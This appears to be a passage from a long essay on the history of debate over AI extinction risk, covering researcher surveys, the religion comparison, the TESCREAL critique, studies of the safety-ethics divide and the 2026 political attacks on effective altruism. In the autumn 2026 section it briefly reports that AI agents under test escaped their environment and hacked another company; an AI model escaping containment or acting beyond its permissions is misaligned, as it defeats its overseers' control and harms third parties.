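Opinion began to shift in 2014, though less than the headlines suggested. That May, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in the *Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. The open letter of 2015 made it respectable to work on safety. Horvitz signed it, and he had also started a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford to continue the 2009 panel's work. But the study's first report, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Andrew Ng, who had sat on that panel, compared working to stop AI from turning evil to working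 on overpopulation on Mars.

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, some of the most respected people in the field publicly changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. LeCun thought the fear was preposterous. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged the potential for "catastrophic" harm.

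Surveys suggest that ordinary researchers' views changed less. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, receiving 352 replies in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% both times, but the share who thought society should give safety research a higher priority rose from about half to 70%. Most of those invited did not reply, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

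### The comparison with religion

The resemblance to religion was easy to see, because believers in the Singularity expected a superhuman power to arrive soon, end the world as people know it, and bring either endless life or destruction. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) helped spread the joke that the Singularity was "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the moment when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven.

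Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, turned the joke into a theory in a 2008 article and in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found four features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the work of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In both, the world is divided between good and bad, the writer feels out of place in it, a completely new world will replace it, and people will live there in purified bodies. In Moravec's version, the division is between machines, which can think quickly and last indefinitely, and human bodies, which forget and die, and people escape by uploading their minds.

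Geraci's comparison with ancient apocalypses explains a good deal about the appeal of the early forums, where members discussed freezing the dead alongside AI. It also helps explain why Roko's basilisk upset some readers, since an all-powerful being that punishes people who knew the truth and did too little is close to a familiar idea of hell. But Geraci was mainly describing optimists, and Yudkowsky's later view has no purified bodies or chosen survivors. Yudkowsky also wants people to prevent the end, whereas ancient apocalyptic writers looked forward to it and thought God had already decided on it.

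The comparison to a sect suggests one test, which is whether people become less confident in their reasoning after a prediction fails. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues described a small group who expected a flood to destroy much of North America in December 1954. When no flood came, some members became more committed. In 2001 the Singularity Institute expected its own AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. When this did not happen, the institute carried on and its members adopted later dates. But missed dates alone don't show that a group is a sect, since physicists who work on fusion power have missed many deadlines too. Applying the test would mean following individual forecasters over many years.

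The comparison to apocalyptic religion also cannot settle whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. People used the language of Armageddon to describe nuclear war, which was a real danger.

### Present harms and future ones

Researchers in AI ethics, who study problems such as biased software and surveillance, objected that talk of extinction took money and attention away from people whom AI was already harming. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller call this the "distraction argument". They contrast it with a "scoping argument" from engineers on the other side, who complain that demands for justice or inclusivity are too vague to turn into a program.

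The two sides clashed openly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on large language models. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied that the letter ignored the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and copying people's work without permission. Gebru had lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over the paper.

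Some of the people who warned about extinction replied bluntly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Tegmark's answer to a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance: "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true of any cause of extinction, including an asteroid impact. It gives a reason to work on extinction first only if extinction is fairly likely and work on one problem takes resources from the other.

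### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Émile Torres, the former longtermist who found Bostrom's 1996 email, went further in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in 2024 in the same special issue of *First Monday* as the study by Ahmed and her colleagues. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmism, in its modern form, is the hope that people will merge with technology and spread through space.) Gebru and Torres argue that these are best understood as one movement. Their argument has four premises:

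1. The same people led, funded or belonged to several of the seven groups.
2. The groups share a set of ideas. They treat intelligence as something that can be measured and increased, and expect advanced AI to bring either utopia or extinction.
3. These ideas descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.
4. The ideas do harm today, because they drive companies to build general AI.

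The early history of the debate supports the claim that these movements shared people. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson all wrote for the extropians list, and Ben Goertzel, once the Singularity Institute's director of research, published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. But the overlap is mostly among leaders and writers. Someone who joined effective altruism to pay for mosquito nets may never have heard of cosmism. In 2023, James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied to an early version of the argument, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and complaining that it ignored left-wing transhumanism.

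The claim about shared ideas is also partly right. Many people in these groups do believe that general AI will decide humanity's future, though some want opposite things done about it. Silva, who accepts the TESCREAL argument, says that fear of an apocalypse has not stopped them from building it and has even encouraged them to build it first. That describes the Singularity Institute in 2001 quite well, but not Yudkowsky in 2026, who wants governments to forbid the project. It also leaves out his quarrel with Thiel.

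To support the claim of descent from eugenics, Gebru and Torres can cite Julian Huxley, the biologist who made the word "transhumanism" known in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. They can also cite Bostrom's email and his 2002 paper, which listed among the existential risks the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, although he expected other developments to make this irrelevant.

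One objection is that old eugenicists sterilised people by force, while most transhumanists want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves. Gebru and Torres recognise this difference and speak of a second wave of eugenics. A more serious objection is that bad origins do not make an idea wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped to invent correlation and regression, which researchers now use to show that a lending program discriminates against black applicants. Yudkowsky's argument about the machine that produces smiles does not depend on any claim about human heredity. Racist beliefs that people still hold do matter, because they can affect whom those people hire and whose suffering they notice.

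The claim about present effects matters most for policy, and the best evidence for it is that Thiel, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried put money into DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. But Google and Meta had commercial reasons to pursue AI regardless of what anyone at Oxford wrote, so the ideology probably explains who founded some of the companies better than it explains the race as a whole. The low pay of workers who label violent images also doesn't depend on whether their employer has heard of longtermism. Gebru and Torres add that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined task. They want engineers to build systems with a limited purpose, which is close to what Drexler recommended from inside FHI.

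### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of the selected papers.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined two people on the same side, significantly more than when they shuffled the labels at random. The links across the divide depended on few people. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of these links, and when they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within one side rose to 90.7%.

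The divide is real but less clear-cut than the headline figure suggests. By Roytburg and Miller's own keyword count, 51% of these authors had written about both subjects. About 17% of the co-authorship links cross the divide, and each of these must involve at least one person who had published on both sides, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned many mixed authors to one side or the other. Specialists in any science also tend to write with similar specialists. The figure therefore shows separation, but it cannot show that hostility or the dispute over extinction caused it.

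Silva compared what the two sides write about, using the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. In numbers this is a rise from about

0.005 × 6,946 ≈ 35 papers

to

0.064 × 20,160 ≈ 1,290 papers.

Direct harm to society was mentioned in 11% of the safety papers, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named black communities.

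Part of this contrast comes from the method. A language model assigned each paper to exactly one category, and the definitions put discrimination under ethics and loss of control under safety. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore almost never count as a safety paper, however its authors described it. The method explains the growth of safety research less easily. But that growth does not show that safety gained at the expense of ethics, because the conferences published nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so both subjects could grow.

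Silva's evidence from company policy is more telling. The main AI companies publish rules for when a model is too dangerous to release without extra precautions. These rules cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, but most set no threshold for discrimination. Silva found two exceptions, at Nvidia and Cohere. Most of these companies have therefore adopted one side's idea of danger, at least for deciding when they must act.

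Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the argument that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. In three survey experiments published in 2025, they showed headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, others about present harms such as bias and false information, and others about benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

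The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which people who worry more about one risk must worry less about another. They do not show whether talk of extinction has diverted money or legislation. A reader can take on a second worry without giving up the first, but a grant-maker with $10 million has to choose what to fund, and a parliament with a week for debate has to choose what to discuss. A single headline also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

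### The attacks of autumn 2026

Politicians had paid little attention to the organisations behind the warnings. In December 2023, Politico's *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult* (Bordelon 2023) reported that the movement's billionaires were spending heavily in Washington to influence AI policy. During the first year of Donald Trump's second presidency, Vice President JD Vance argued that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes both Vance and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who complained of a "doomer industrial complex". Fortune (2025) reported in November that Sacks described this complex as a billion-dollar plot by effective altruist billionaires.

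The quarrel became national in September 2026. In July OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and hacked another company. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post on X and wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 170 million views by the time the conservative blogger DataRepublican described what followed in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. Within days Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Right-wing users on X began to ask whether all this was a campaign, looked up who funded the organisations involved, and kept finding effective altruists.

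The US Defense Department responded by posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) records both statements, along with Trump's remark to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". The department later promised that the United States would "NEVER be an effective-altruist country", and its secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of "defective altruism". Vance said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop!"

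Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reproduces posts in which Trump developed his argument. He wrote that people who expect AI to destroy the world had said the same about climate change, and that they were working for others who did not have the country's interests in mind. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. But Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky did not come from climate campaigning. Calling the warning a "hoax" also implies that those giving it know it is false, which is hard to reconcile with their messages to one another in 1998, when the subject offered them very little money or influence.

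The most quoted document of the autumn was a memo accusing effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The memo circulated in the White House, and some newspapers called it a White House memo. It named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's allies regarded him as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration that year.

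The line about shrimp comes from attempts to compare the suffering of different species. DataRepublican cites research by Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to effective altruism, in which 32 shrimps have the same "moral weight" as one person. Farmers kill at least 400 billion shrimps a year, which on that scale would equal

400 billion ÷ 32 = 12.5 billion people,

more than the population of the world. DataRepublican admits that Rethink Priorities does not present the weights as absolute ratios. The calculation shows how strange the movement's priorities can look to outsiders, but it has no bearing on AI. A person who cares nothing for shrimps can still fear a machine that nobody can switch off.

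Attacks came from the left as well as the right. On 12 October The New Republic, a left-wing magazine, accused effective altruism of excusing the power of the rich and deferring to a chosen elite, and Yudkowsky of seeing himself as a kind of messiah. It gave the example of a charity that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners into work, which an effective altruist might regard as harmful because the same money could buy mosquito nets and save as many as eight lives a week. The magazine's moral objection does not depend on the figure of eight, which is probably too high. The totals that the philosopher Peter Singer gives for GiveWell's recommended charities ($2.6 billion donated and 340,000 lives saved) work out at about $7,600 a life, or 1.3 lives for $10,000.

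Researchers who worry about present harms gained nothing from the government's contempt for people who worry about future ones. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, points out that the administration's March 2026 plan for AI legislation left out discrimination by algorithms altogether. Sacks had called state laws against such discrimination "ideological meddling" the previous December. Both groups lost in Washington, contrary to the distraction argument, which implies that each should gain when the other loses attention.

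### Old charges and new ones

Several of the charges were much older than the people making them seemed to realise.

| Charge | Before 2015 | In autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings are a religion | "The Rapture for nerds"; Geraci's theory | A "wacky cult" |
| The danger is not real | The AAAI panel thought it unlikely | Trump called it a hoax |
| The moral arithmetic is absurd | Pascal's mugging | "Future hypothetical people over the living" |
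| Rich donors are behind it | Little money to object to | A "Doomer Industrial Complex" |
| Companies want rules that shut out rivals | No large AI company was asking for rules | An AI "cartel" |
| It serves foreigners or America's enemies | No close equivalent | "Americanism, not effective altruism" |

Of the outsiders' responses, the comparison to religion changed least. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, an attack from the right, calls the movement a "secular cult" given to apocalyptic prophecies. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, said in 2025 that secular people in Silicon Valley were "filling the God-shaped hole in their heart" with general AI, according to The Blaze's *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026). Geraci had used the comparison to understand why people found the ideas attractive, but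 by 2026 critics mostly used it to dismiss them.

Karnofsky had already objected to letting enormous stakes outweigh tiny probabilities, but he examined the institute's reasoning and said what would change his mind. The memo contains a similar complaint in a single phrase.

The charge about money is newer than the others because the funding is more recent. It also has the most truth in it, since a few donors did pay for much of the field. Compact, a conservative magazine, counts $1.25 billion in grants from six funders close to effective altruism in 2025. However, that sum covers more than AI, and a list of grants shows who paid for an organisation, not that anyone arranged for Coxon to resign or Amodei to write his essay. *The Dossier*'s "The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant" argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel, because small competitors could not afford to comply.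 This is the old worry about regulatory capture, and the details of any law should address it.

The nationalist criticism was new. Early critics thought the warnings were wrong or a waste of money, and none of the best known called them disloyal. Erwin, in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, was already making that accusation in December 2025, on the grounds that the movement puts all of humanity ahead of family and neighbours. By September Sankar was comparing the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, as Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*. A pause in America alone could leave China ahead, but Amodei wanted international coordination that included China, and MIRI wanted a ban everywhere. Critics can reasonably doubt that China would keep such an agreement, but that is different from saying that the people who propose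 one want China to win.

The right has meanwhile taken up the left's charge of eugenics. Gebru and Torres accused longtermists of it because of the movement's ideas about intelligence. The Dossier accuses Singer, whose views on newborn infants have angered conservatives for decades, and argues that he judges the value of a human life by mental ability.

### The movement's reply

Effective altruism has no leader, so nobody could answer for the whole movement. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer wrote that he at first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire. He asked how a government that had set up a Department of Government Efficiency could oppose effectiveness. He also described the lives the movement's charities had saved and noted that Alan Turing had warned about intelligent machines in the 1950s.

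Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He said it was false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health has received much more of the money for many years. He saw the attention as an opportunity, and pointed to attendance at the movement's October conference in New York. His remarks appear in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an agency report from November.

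Robinson's point about money addresses the belief that effective altruists care only about AI, but not Sacks's point about where the AI safety movement gets its funds. A geneticist at the New York conference credited effective altruists, saying that without such pioneers nobody would take the issue seriously today.

Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and her brother Dario has said in interviews that he is not a member of the movement. Still, the company has ties to the movement through its early investors, who included Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

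*The Economist* offered one of the more balanced outside judgements in an editorial that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. *The Economist* considered the attacks on effective altruism too crude, and complained that opponents preferred attacking the movement's members to answering their arguments. It noted that effective altruists had repeatedly predicted rapid progress in AI, and that many of the year's safety incidents resembled scenarios from their old blog posts. It also thought they had probably sped up AI progress by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic.
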